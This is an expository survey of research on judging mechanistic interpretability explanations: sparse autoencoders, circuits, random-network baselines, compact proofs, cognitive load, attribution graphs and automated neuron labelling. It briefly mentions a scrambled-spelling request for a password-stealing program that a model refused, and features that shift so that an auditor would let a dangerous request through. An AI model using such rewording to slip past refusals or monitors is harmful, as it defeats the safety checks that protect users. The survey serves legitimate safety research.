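Prediction on new inputs is a better check, because the explanation can fail it. How much better depends on how different the new inputs are from earlier ones. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether the features found by sparse autoencoders and similar tools persist when a request is reworded. In their example, a request about growing a culture activates features related to pathogens. After a slight rewording, the dominant features concern workplace culture, so an auditor who relied on them would let the request through.

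They measured this by comparing the 20 most active features before and after each change. In the worst-affected layer of GPT-2's autoencoder, only eight or nine of the 20 remained after they replaced one word with a synonym, and about two remained after a language model rephrased the whole sentence. The other tools and models they tried kept roughly 11 to 16 after a one-word change. Some of the instability probably comes from the network itself, since GPT-2 changed its prediction of the next word for 21 percent of the one-word substitutions. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes a similar problem with circuits, which can change substantially when researchers use different examples of the same concept.

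A wrong explanation can also predict well. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial data with known true features. Three of the four leading autoencoder designs accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the data but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features.

Intervening in the network is a stronger check, but a patch can produce the expected result by a route that the network never uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) demonstrates this in a toy network with three hidden units. The first unit copies the input but doesn't affect the output. The second is always zero, though changing it would change the output. The third carries the input to the output.

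Suppose the output is twice the second unit plus the third. For an input of 3, the units are (3, 0, 3) and the output is 3. A researcher patches in activations from a run with input 7, where the units are (7, 0, 7), but only along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The first unit differs by 4 between the runs and the second by 0, and the patch splits this difference evenly, adding 2 to each. The units become (5, 2, 3), and the output is 2 × 2 + 3 = 7. This is the same output the researcher would see if that direction carried the input, but the patch produced it by activating the second unit, which is normally zero.

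Something like this can happen in language models. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) describes a case where patching one direction within a layer reduced a model's preference for the right name by 46.7 percent, while patching the entire layer changed it by only 8 percent. Such a large gap between the effect of part of a layer and the effect of the whole is suspicious. But it isn't conclusive, because a direction that the same researchers had validated also had a larger effect than patching everything at its location. Other researchers replied that effects of this kind can still be meaningful.

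### Explaining a network that has learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists placed a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found spots in its brain whose activity predicted the emotional situations. A scan covers so many spots that some will match almost any pattern by chance, and the analysis hadn't corrected for the number of comparisons.

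Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has a similar problem. Their equivalent of the salmon is a network with random weights. It has learned nothing, so any account of how it learned a task must be wrong. They review evidence that several kinds of methods nevertheless produce plausible explanations of such networks.

- Saliency maps can still look sensible after someone randomises the network.
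- Probes can read properties of a sentence from random networks with surprisingly high accuracy.
- Sparse autoencoders can find apparently meaningful features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that in many settings autoencoders scored about as well on random transformers as on trained ones, both for reconstruction and for how well AI-written labels fitted their features.
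- Circuit searches on very small networks can return several incompatible explanations, even when the weights are random.
- Causal abstraction, which matches the steps of a proposed algorithm to a network's internal states and tests the match by intervention, can succeed on random networks too. A mathematical proof shows that this is a general weakness of the existing methods.

A probe can find information even in a random network, because such a network still gives different words different activations. The probe can learn that the activations for "dreadful" tend to go with bad film reviews, just as it could learn this from the words themselves. Its success shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network learned to extract it.

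The remedy Méloux and colleagues propose is to run the same method on many copies of the network with new random weights and see how often they do as well as the trained one. If $B$ is the number of random copies and $m$ is the number that score at least as high, then

$$p = \frac{1 + m}{B + 1}.$$

A small $p$ means that random computation would rarely produce a score this good. With 20 random copies, the lowest possible value was 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. If one copy had matched the trained network, the value would have risen to 0.095 and the result would no longer have been significant.

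Their own experiments covered only probes. The first tested whether BERT's layers encoded if a film review was positive or negative. Every layer beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random copies, although the later layers came closer. When they probed for parts of speech, only the middle layers passed. A third probe used a small language model called Pythia-160m to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The final layers clearly beat copies in which the team had randomised everything except the initial encoding of the words. So the test rejects some findings and keeps others. The sentiment result doesn't show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment, because with 20 copies, a layer fails if even one copy matches it by chance.

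Researchers can apply the same idea to a tool instead of a network. Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network but fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values. These autoencoders scored slightly lower than fully trained ones for interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and probing (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly higher when used to change the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72).

Méloux and colleagues call beating a random network a very low bar for an explanation. An explanation that passes this test has picked up something the network learned in training, but may describe it wrongly.

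### Eighty-five circuits for one behaviour

Even a demanding set of tests may not single out one explanation. Members of the same group showed this in an earlier paper, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025), using networks so small that they could try every possibility. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

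There are many ways to check whether exactly one of two inputs is 1. One procedure checks whether at least one input is 1 and then rules out the case where both are. Another checks for the first input without the second, then for the second without the first, and accepts either. Both always give the same answer, so nobody could tell them apart by their outputs. Mechanistic interpretability is supposed to determine which one a network uses by looking at the steps between input and output.

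The team tried the two main strategies for explaining a network. The first is to find a circuit and then interpret it. They found 85 circuits that gave every answer correctly with the rest of the network removed. They could read the neurons of each circuit as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations. The second strategy is to start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. They tried two algorithms and found 159 places where one or the other matched perfectly under intervention, with each algorithm matching at least once. Most of the explanations were incompatible with one another.

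Other networks also had many circuit interpretations. As the team widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, presumably because this left less spare capacity. But a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

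Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks are toys, and large language models might be different, but *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in GPT-2. On a standard task, working out which of two people in a sentence receives something, one circuit with 1,158 connections and another with 1,289 each got every answer right on their own. They shared only 96 connections. A circuit's perfect score is therefore poor evidence that it is the only one, though the search penalised overlap, so the result doesn't show that researchers would normally find circuits this different.

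Different circuits may still carry out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying a repeated sequence from five language models, using common words for some circuits and rare words for others. The circuits looked specialised, but those found with rare words also worked on common ones, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most of the circuits were enough to recover at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. The circuits differed because the search algorithm had to drop some of several interchangeable connections, and small differences in the input determined which ones it dropped.

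This makes some of the variety less worrying, but it can't account for the "exclusive or" network, where many of the explanations conflicted about what the same neurons were computing. Whether that matters depends on what people want from an explanation. An engineer who needs to predict and control a network can use any explanation that lets her do so, just as physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different things but predict the same results. A person who wants to know what the network will do in unfamiliar cases has more reason to worry, because explanations that make the same predictions on every test so far may make different ones on the next.

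In the dead salmon paper, Méloux and colleagues suggest treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions about the network the explanation must answer, what form it may take, and how they will score its errors. If several explanations do equally well, the researchers should report all of them, much as a pollster reports a margin of error.

### Proofs that get shorter with insight

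A proof can cover every possible input, at least for a small network, so no cases go untested. The easiest way to prove how accurate a network is requires no understanding of how it works, only running it on every input and counting the correct answers. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest, a task with $64^4$ = 16,777,216 possible inputs.

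This soon becomes impossible as inputs get longer, so a practical proof has to use some structure in the network to cover many inputs at once. Gross and colleagues therefore propose judging an explanation by the proof it makes possible. A better explanation should let someone guarantee a given level of accuracy with less computation.

The network gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and it copies whatever it attends to. If the two largest numbers are 50 and 49, about 77 percent of its attention goes to 50 and 23 percent to 49, so it outputs 50.

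The first shortcut works because attention blends the contributions of the numbers it reads. For example, the network must be right on the sequence 12, 50, 31, 8 if it is right on every simpler sequence made from 50, the final 8 and at most one of the other two numbers. So the proof needs to check only sequences with at most three distinct numbers. The second shortcut works because attention depends almost entirely on the size of each number. The proof can group all the numbers well below the largest and assume the worst case among them.

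The team applied 102 proof strategies to 151 trained networks, whose true accuracy averaged 99.92 percent. These are some of the results.

| Proof strategy | Approximate arithmetic operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also lump small numbers together | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a trick for separating averages from variation | 2 million | 34.9% |

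The first shortcut cuts the work by a factor of about four million and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The second cuts the work much less and lowers the guarantee far more, because it assumes the worst about everything in a group. The proofs in the last two rows take about the same amount of work, but only one uses the knowledge that a particular quantity varies a lot with the largest number and only a little with the others. Using that knowledge doubles the guarantee.

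Such a guarantee holds even if the explanation behind it is wrong, because each strategy comes with a theorem that its calculation never overstates the accuracy of any network of this kind, whatever its weights. A bad explanation only weakens the guarantee. A person can therefore rely on the result without understanding the network or trusting whoever explained it. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that researchers can use compact proofs to assess the accuracy and simplicity of any mechanistic explanation, whatever method produced it.

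Gross and colleagues call the obstacle compounding structureless noise. Every explanation leaves out small irregularities in the weights. These mostly cancel in practice, but nobody can explain why in a way that a proof could use, so the proof must allow for the worst possible combination. When the team simplified three of the matrices that control attention, each error was small, but the worst-case error in the matrices' product was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless.

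Depth makes this worse. If each layer can multiply earlier errors by up to $K$ and adds a new error of up to $\delta$, the worst-case error after layer $l$ is

$$\varepsilon_l = K\varepsilon_{l-1} + \delta.$$

With $K = 2$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the worst case after ten layers is about 10.2, more than a thousand times the error from a single layer. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) uses a bound of this form to show how to build a proof automatically from a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder that covers several layers. The method gives useful guarantees for single layers of a small model that writes children's stories, but not yet for the whole model. Ladner and Althoff also worked one layer at a time. They retrained GPT-2's autoencoder and cut the largest error they couldn't rule out by about 90 percent, but they could still prove survival under rewording for only two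 or three of its top 20 features.

If automatic proof construction succeeds, proof length will measure understanding in a weaker sense. A short proof shows that a person or a program found structure in the network. Gross and colleagues wrote their proofs by hand, and could then say why the network works. A program that turned a dictionary of features into a short proof would give people an equally good guarantee without anyone learning to predict, explain or change the network.

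### A dispute about shuffling cards

Proofs have already helped with one disagreement. Five cards can be shuffled into 120 orders, and two shuffles in a row always have the same effect as some single shuffle. Researchers trained small networks to identify that single shuffle, a task much like clock addition but with a more complicated structure. Two teams then studied such networks and described different algorithms.

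In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai and colleagues argued that the network represents each shuffle as a matrix, chosen so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined shuffle. In their account, the network multiplies the matrices for its two inputs and compares the product with each candidate answer. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that the network instead sorts shuffles into sets, such as the 24 that send the first card to the third place. In this account, a neuron is inactive when the right answer belongs to its set, and otherwise raises the scores of the shuffles outside it. The network narrows down the answer by combining many such neurons.

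Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that every network they examined fitted both Chughtai and colleagues' description and Stander and colleagues' description. Each team had identified a real property of individual neurons, but neither had explained precisely how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues had treated the network's nonlinear step as a black box. Stander and colleagues' description fitted many possible sets of weights, including some that would give wrong answers.

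In the unified account, the matrices rearrange a small set of points. With four cards, the points can be the corners of a tetrahedron, and each shuffle moves the corners onto one another. With five cards, there are typically five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. A candidate's score therefore depends only on how it differs from the right answer, not on which two shuffles went in. So an ideal network of this kind that gets one pair right must get all 14,400 pairs right. Wu and colleagues turned this into a proof in four steps.

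1. Use the explanation to build an idealised version of the trained network.
2. Calculate how far the right answer's score exceeds the best wrong answer's in the idealised version.
3. Calculate the most that the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the inputs for which the lead is larger than the possible difference. The real network must get all of these right.

They tried this on 100 networks. Checking every input took 2.20 seconds on average, while the proof from the unified account took 0.75 seconds. That proof guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 of the networks and nothing for about half, while a proof built on Stander and colleagues' account guaranteed nothing for any network. The team found that many of the networks where the unified account's proof failed did depart from the account, for example by lacking some of the neurons it requires.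 Among the 55 networks without such departures, the proof guaranteed 91.7 percent accuracy on average.

The unified account also explained why networks learn one kind of four-dimensional matrix much more often than another, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The first kind needs only five points, and therefore 25 neurons, while the second needs ten points and 100 neurons.

Stander and colleagues had tested their account by intervening in their networks, but this had not exposed the gap, because the results were consistent with the account. Wu and colleagues ran the same interventions on a network for which they knew the account couldn't be right, and the results were again consistent with it. Consistent results from these interventions therefore do little to support an explanation, though other results could have counted against it.

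Proofs have nearly the opposite weakness. A strong guarantee is good evidence for an explanation, but a guarantee of zero may only mean that the proof was clumsy. In this case, researchers who favoured another explanation translated the rival account into a proof. They acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been unnecessarily harsh, and that turning an informal explanation into a proof is an informal step.

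### Checking that it was the right claim

A similar informal step comes at the other end of the process, where someone has to state what the proof should establish. Engineers call this statement a formal specification, and often say that people can read specifications and judge whether they are right. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) found 25 papers that made this claim about one family of specifications, but no paper had tested it on anyone but its own authors.

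They ran the test themselves with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Participants saw the starting position of a simple game of capture the flag and a specification that the blue team's plans had to obey. They had to decide whether the specification was valid, meaning that every plan that obeyed it would win. Suppose the specification requires blue to reach the flag within ten moves and return home within twenty, but doesn't require blue to avoid the red players. Many plans that obey it will win, but others will lose, so it is invalid.

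Participants were right 45 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing among the three possible answers. They did fairly well on valid specifications, but when a specification allowed blue to lose, they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suspect that many looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Translating the symbols into English didn't significantly improve accuracy, although participants preferred the English version. Those who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but were very confident whether they were right or wrong.

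The task was new to everyone, so the study can't show how well a professional would do after years of checking specifications. But a later study had a similar result with people doing a task closer to their usual work. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and their colleagues (2026) asked 86 programmers to judge assertions, which are short conditions that a program's output must meet. The programmers recognised 74 percent of the correct assertions but only 49 percent of the incorrect ones, about the same as chance. They were equally confident about both. Plain-English explanations didn't help overall, and poor ones made people more confident than no explanation did.

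In one of the study's examples, a language model wrote a one-line assertion for a function that should report whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than some threshold. The assertion requires, in effect, that if the function answers yes, the list must contain two unequal numbers closer than the threshold. A function that always answers no would satisfy this reasonable-looking assertion, while a correct function that answers yes for a list containing 3 twice would fail it. A computer could prove without error that the first function meets the assertion, but the proof would be useless to the programmer.

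Software can help people find such mistakes by generating cases that satisfy a specification but look wrong. Siu and colleagues recommend showing people example plans alongside the rules, or asking them to choose between several specifications instead of approving one. Leaving the whole judgement to software is harder. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) found that two automatic ways of vetting machine-written specifications accepted incorrect ones for many tasks. Any program that checks a specification, however good, has to compare it with some other statement of what people want, and someone has to judge whether that statement is right.

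Students who used *LeanSide* (2026), a system that translates ordinary-language proofs into a form a computer can check, seem to have grasped this. When the system marked a whole proof as verified, students who had doubted it didn't immediately become more confident. Their confidence rose substantially once they had checked that each formal step matched what they meant.

The same judgement is needed even for a network that only picks the largest of four numbers. Gross and colleagues' guarantees cover average accuracy when all sequences are equally likely. The network copies numbers below about 7 less reliably, but only about one sequence in 7,000 consists entirely of such numbers, so a network could get all of those wrong and still be more than 99.9 percent accurate. If someone planned to use it only on small numbers, the proof would be valid but would not support that use. A computer can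 check the proof, but a person has to specify which inputs matter.

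## How much of an explanation can a person hold in mind?

Someone who wants to understand a network has to keep enough of the explanation in mind to reason with it, whereas a proof can be valid even if nobody follows it. Working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about, is small. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put its capacity at about seven items, and later estimates are closer to four. What counts as one item depends on what the person already knows. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of CIAFBINSA, which is nine letters to someone who doesn't recognise them but three items (CIA, FBI and NSA) to someone who does. Psychologists call such an item a chunk.

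### Three kinds of mental effort

Cognitive load is the demand a task places on working memory. The educational psychologist John Sweller and his colleagues divided it into three parts, which are easy to apply to someone studying a circuit diagram.

- Intrinsic load comes from the matter itself, mainly from how many things she has to consider together. A circuit in which each step depends on one other step is easier than one in which each depends on five.
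- Extraneous load comes from poor presentation. If she has to look up every node's label in a separate window, she spends effort that teaches her nothing about the network.
- Germane load is the effort that produces learning, such as predicting what will happen when she disables a node and working out why she was wrong.

Some later versions of the theory treat germane load as the effort a person spends on the intrinsic difficulty, not as a separate source of load. In either version, a tool can make a task easier by removing wasted effort, such as the effort of reading a cluttered diagram, or by removing effort that was teaching the user something. When a tool makes a prediction for the user, she doesn't gain the ability she would have built by making it herself. This may be why the practitioners did worse with ready-made charts than without them. A single workload rating, like the one PatchLens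 users gave, can't show which kind of effort a tool removed.

### Longer rules and new concepts

Narayanan and colleagues measured what makes an explanation slow to use. They gave people a list of if-then rules describing an alien's tastes in food, some facts about the alien's situation, and a recommended meal. Participants had to decide whether the meal followed from the rules. Because the aliens were fictional, participants could not rely on what they already knew. A second version used medicines instead of meals. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), by much the same team, added two tasks: predicting the recommendation, and judging whether a change in the alien's situation would affect whether the recommendation was right.

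The two studies recruited 600 and 900 people online and kept 452 and 367 of them, mostly by excluding those who failed the practice questions. The table shows the estimated extra time, in seconds, taken by people who answered correctly.

| Change to the explanation | 2018, meals | 2018, medicines | 2019, meals | 2019, medicines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.8 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more new concept | 8.4 | 4.6 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
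| Naming the concepts instead of spelling them out | 15.3 | 11.8 | 7.9 | 13.0 |
| One more repetition of a term | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

The cost of an extra line fell by about two-thirds between the studies, while a new concept cost several seconds in both. So the number of new concepts seems to be a better guide to difficulty than length. (The 2019 figures for repetition could easily be chance.)

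The third row surprised the researchers, who had expected people to answer faster when the rules defined "windy" once, as "checking the news or coughing", and then used the name. People were slower, perhaps because they had to jump between the definition and the rule that used it. Interpretability researchers name features all the time, but this result may not apply to names they use for long. Every question introduced a new alien with new rules, so participants had to learn each name and then used it for a minute or so at most. Someone who has worked with the term "residual stream" for years has had time to make up for the effort of learning it.

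The size of an explanation had little effect on accuracy. Both teams asked participants to put accuracy before speed, so a harder explanation mostly made them slower. The rules also stayed on the screen and were never longer than about 15 lines, so these studies can't show at what size people start to fail. But Lage and colleagues found that people were slower and less accurate when judging the effect of a change than when predicting a recommendation. Judging the effect of a change is also closer to what people need to do to control a network.

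### The apartment with three bathrooms

Showing people more of a model can also draw their attention away from the case they are judging. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices, usually with a simple model's help. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area and distance from the subway. The groups differed in whether the model used two of those facts or all eight, and whether participants could see its weights. The two-fact model added \$350,000 for every bathroom and \$1,000 for every square foot.

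People who saw the two-fact model's weights were the best at predicting its estimates. Those who saw all eight weights were the worst, behind even people who saw no weights. Seeing the weights didn't make either group's own price estimates more accurate.

The team then showed everyone an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two extra bathrooms added \$700,000 to the model's estimate, which a sensible buyer would not pay. In the first two experiments, people who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The gap disappeared in the third experiment, where participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model. It returned in the fourth, except among people who were told in red text that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual.

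Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute the gap to information overload. That may not be quite right, because the fourth experiment used only the two-fact model, and people should be able to hold two weights in working memory easily. The weights may instead have distracted people from the apartment, or made an unreasonable price look justified. The red message would have helped in any of these cases.

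The researchers had seen from the weights that the model overvalued bathrooms, and they designed the apartment to exploit this. The same two weights that helped them find the flaw made it harder for participants to price the apartment. The participants were laypeople using one very simple model, so the result may not carry over to specialists, but it counts against the assumption that showing people a model's internals can only help them.

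### Reading a network part by part

GPT-2 XL, a tiny model by current standards, has 307,200 neurons. A person who spent one minute reading each would need 5,120 hours, or more than two and a half years of full-time work, and would have forgotten most of the early ones by the end. Spending a minute on every pair of neurons would take nearly 400,000 working years. Researchers therefore have to choose what to look at.

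*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), by a team at Anthropic, examines which parts of a model contributed to one output on one prompt. The result is an attribution graph, which the team makes in four steps.

1. They train a second network to imitate the parts of the model that process each token separately, using features that are mostly inactive. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in 2024, the largest version had 30 million features.
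2. They run the prompt and draw a node for each active feature and an edge for each direct effect of one feature on another. About a hundred features are active at each token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges.
3. They prune the graph, keeping the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output.
4. They group nodes that play the same role into a single box, by hand.

To measure influence, they rescale the edges so that those entering each node add up to 1, and put them in a matrix $A$. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and the matrix

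$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

adds up all the paths between each pair of nodes. Suppose one feature supplies half of a second feature's input, and the second supplies 40 percent of the output's. That path has a strength of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If the first feature also supplies 10 percent of the output's input directly, its total influence is 0.3.

With the default settings, pruning typically removes about nine-tenths of the graph's nodes and a fifth of the behaviour it explains. The team gives figures for one prompt that asks for an acronym. The completeness score measures roughly how much of the important nodes' input the pruned graph accounts for.

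| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The smallest graph, with 27 nodes, gets more than half the possible score, while going from 137 nodes to 236 adds only 0.04. But 27 is still several times what a person can hold in mind, so the researchers also group nodes. In another acronym prompt, about a "National Digital Analytics Group", three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts. The researchers merged the three into one box because only the word's first letter matters here. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method produced all the groups they needed.

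Anthropic estimated in March 2025 that understanding the circuits in one attribution graph took a few hours, even for a prompt of only tens of words. Its paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that the graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If "a few hours" means three, and failures take as long as successes, each success takes about 12 hours. "Satisfying" is the researchers' own judgement, though they tested their published examples by changing features in the original model and checking the effects.

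### Replacing many facts with a rule

People get around the limits of working memory mainly by compression, replacing many facts with a rule that generates them. Few people could memorise the 12,769 sums on a clock with 113 hours, but most people can remember to add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more.

One of Lindsey and colleagues' examples shows how this can work for a language model. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". After pruning and grouping, the main path in the graph runs from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Someone who remembers that the model finds the state and then its capital can predict that replacing the Texas features with California ones should make it answer "Sacramento", which it did when researchers tried it. The rule is easy to remember and covers many cases the person has never seen.

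*Evaluating Explanations* distinguishes three measures of an explanation's simplicity: the number of things it refers to, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest computer program that could produce it. These measures can give different results. A diagram with six boxes refers to few things, but its full description is long if each box stands for a dozen features. The length of a description also depends on the reader's background knowledge, so no explanation is simple for everyone. The account of clock addition as rotation is short for people who know trigonometry but very long for people who would have to learn it first. Similarly, the letters CIAFBINSA are easier to remember for people who recognize the names of the three agencies.

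In *Unpacking Interpretability*, Pegler, Jäkel and colleagues (2026) looked for the properties that make a computer's answer seem easy to understand. They gave 73 people pairs of equally good solutions to a packing puzzle, in which seven to nine items had to go into four to six bins, and asked them to choose the solution they found easier to understand. Participants preferred solutions with three properties.

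- The display listed the items and bins in order of size.
- The solution was close to what someone would get by filling the largest bin first with the largest items that fit.
- Each bin had simple contents, such as a few items that nearly filled it.

A typical difference in one of these properties shifted the probability of choosing a solution by about 6 to 9 percentage points, and the properties accounted for only about 8 percent of the variation in choices. The first property affects only extraneous load, since sorting a display doesn't change the solution. The effect of the second suggests that people like solutions they could have produced with a rule they already know. But Pegler and colleagues asked only which solution seemed easier and did not check whether people could use the preferred ones better, for instance to spot an error or adapt the packing to a new item.

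### What the short version omits

A rule is short because it leaves things out, and a reasonable standard for good explanations can favour leaving out exactly what people need to know. *Evaluating Explanations* scores an explanation $E$ by

$$\log \text{Acc}(E) - k(E),$$

where $\text{Acc}(E)$ is the probability that the explanation gives to what researchers observed, and $k(E)$ is its complexity. An extra clause is worth adding only if it improves the fit by more than it adds to the complexity.

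Suppose a model refuses 9,999 of 10,000 dangerous requests. One explanation is that it refuses except for an unexplained slip once in 10,000 times. Another adds a clause that identifies the request it will answer. If explanations are scored on length and fit, both measured in bits, the clause improves the fit by only about 15 bits, roughly the space a computer uses to store two letters. No useful description of the exception is that short, so the explanation without it scores better. Yet someone responsible for safety would want the clause more than anything else in the explanation. This is a precise version of Hendrycks and Hiscott's worry about short explanations. People can still compress explanations, but they should weigh omissions by how much harm they could do as well as by how often they matter.

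Attribution graphs have left out important information in several ways. In one case, Ameisen and colleagues used scrambled spelling to ask Claude 3.5 Haiku for a password-stealing program, and the model refused. The team couldn't trace why it refused, because nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, which stand for whatever the imitation network failed to capture.

For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for text that follows "(b)". It did not show how the model had picked out 1945. The method took the model's attention as given, so its graphs showed what information moved between positions but not why. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) described a way to add the missing explanation to the graphs. This fills a serious gap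 but gives the reader more to keep in mind.

The graphs also include only active features by default, although an inactive one can be essential to explaining an answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that make it say it can't answer, and features for familiar names switch them off. To explain why it makes up facts about someone, researchers need to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive. They found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

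Error nodes mark where a graph is missing something, but missing attention and inactive features go unmarked. The completeness score doesn't count them either, so a graph can score well while omitting the step that decided the answer. A warning could help, as it did with the three-bathroom apartment, but the researchers had planted that case and knew when to show it. With a language model, someone would first have to work out which prompts the short account doesn't cover.

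### Dividing an explanation among many people

If one person can't hold an explanation in mind, perhaps a group can. 128 people could go through all of GPT-2 XL's neurons in a 40-hour week, at a minute each. The work of making attribution graphs is also easy to share, since Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that lets anyone make them for models with public weights. Understanding is harder to share, because the members of the group have to combine what they know without each learning all of it.

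Two people who each understand part of a model's computation can sometimes combine what they know. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one set of features estimates the total at around 92 and another computes the last digit, 5, which together give 95. A researcher who had studied only the first set and a colleague who had studied only the second could combine their knowledge in one sentence. They could also predict that if someone suppresses the features for the 6 in 36, the model might get the last digit by adding 9 to itself, which gives an answer ending in 8. Ameisen and colleagues ran this experiment, and the model answered 98. But when they suppressed the 9, the model answered 91, while the same reasoning gives 92, so the combined account is useful but incomplete.

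This division works because each part of the computation passes on a short result. Other behaviour may be harder to divide. Ameisen and colleagues changed features in the version of the model that their graphs describe, made the same changes in the real model, and compared the effects. The effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. So even if one person explained the early layers well and another explained the late ones well, their explanations might not combine into a good account of the whole. But many features that look strongly connected are never active at the same time, so a group would have far fewer interactions to study than there are possible pairs.

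When researchers divide a network among themselves, someone still has to put the parts together, and that person's working memory is as small as everyone else's. She can't absorb everything her colleagues know, so each of them has to decide what to leave out of the summaries they send her. If a danger arises only when two neurons fire together, as in Nanda's example of pointed objects and socks, the people who studied them separately have little reason to mention either one. Dividing the work lets a group study far more of a network than one person could, but it works best when someone already has a rough idea of which parts interact.

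## What people learn when AI systems do the interpreting

Researchers who can't examine every part of a network themselves can use AI models to write or test explanations of those parts. This approach, called automated interpretability, began with short labels for single neurons. At its most extensive, an AI agent chooses the experiments, runs them and writes the explanation. People who read that explanation may have done none of the work through which researchers usually come to understand a network.

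### A label, a simulation and a score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced the first widely used method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They had GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, label every neuron in GPT-2 XL. The method has three steps.

1. GPT-4 sees some short texts with the neuron's activation next to each token, and writes a brief explanation of what the neuron responds to.
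2. GPT-4 then works from the explanation alone. It reads a text without the activations and predicts how strongly the neuron will activate at each token.
3. A program compares the predictions with the real activations and gives the explanation a score.

In its simplest form, the score is a correlation. If $a_i$ is the real activation at token $i$, $s_i$ is the predicted one, and a bar marks an average, then

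$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})(s_i - \bar{s})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2 \, \sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2}}.$$

Suppose a neuron reads "It rained. We stayed home." and two explanations compete.

| | It | rained | . | We | stayed | home | . | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | |
| Predicted from "full stops" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.99 |
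| Predicted from "weather" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.28 |

The label "full stops" easily scores highest, but it doesn't explain what the neuron is for. In its summary of the project, OpenAI notes that such a neuron might prepare the model to start the next word with a capital letter, or might help it count sentences. The label would score 0.99 in either case, so someone who read it couldn't predict what would go wrong if a researcher disabled the neuron. OpenAI also warns that a label only describes a correlation, so even one with a high score could do very badly on unfamiliar kinds of text.

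Only about 0.3 percent of the neurons, just over 1,000, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. Most of those neurons were not very interesting, and the team found many interesting ones that GPT-4 couldn't explain well. GPT-4's explanations were also worse than people's, though scores rose when the team used more capable models or had GPT-4 look for counterexamples and revise its explanations.

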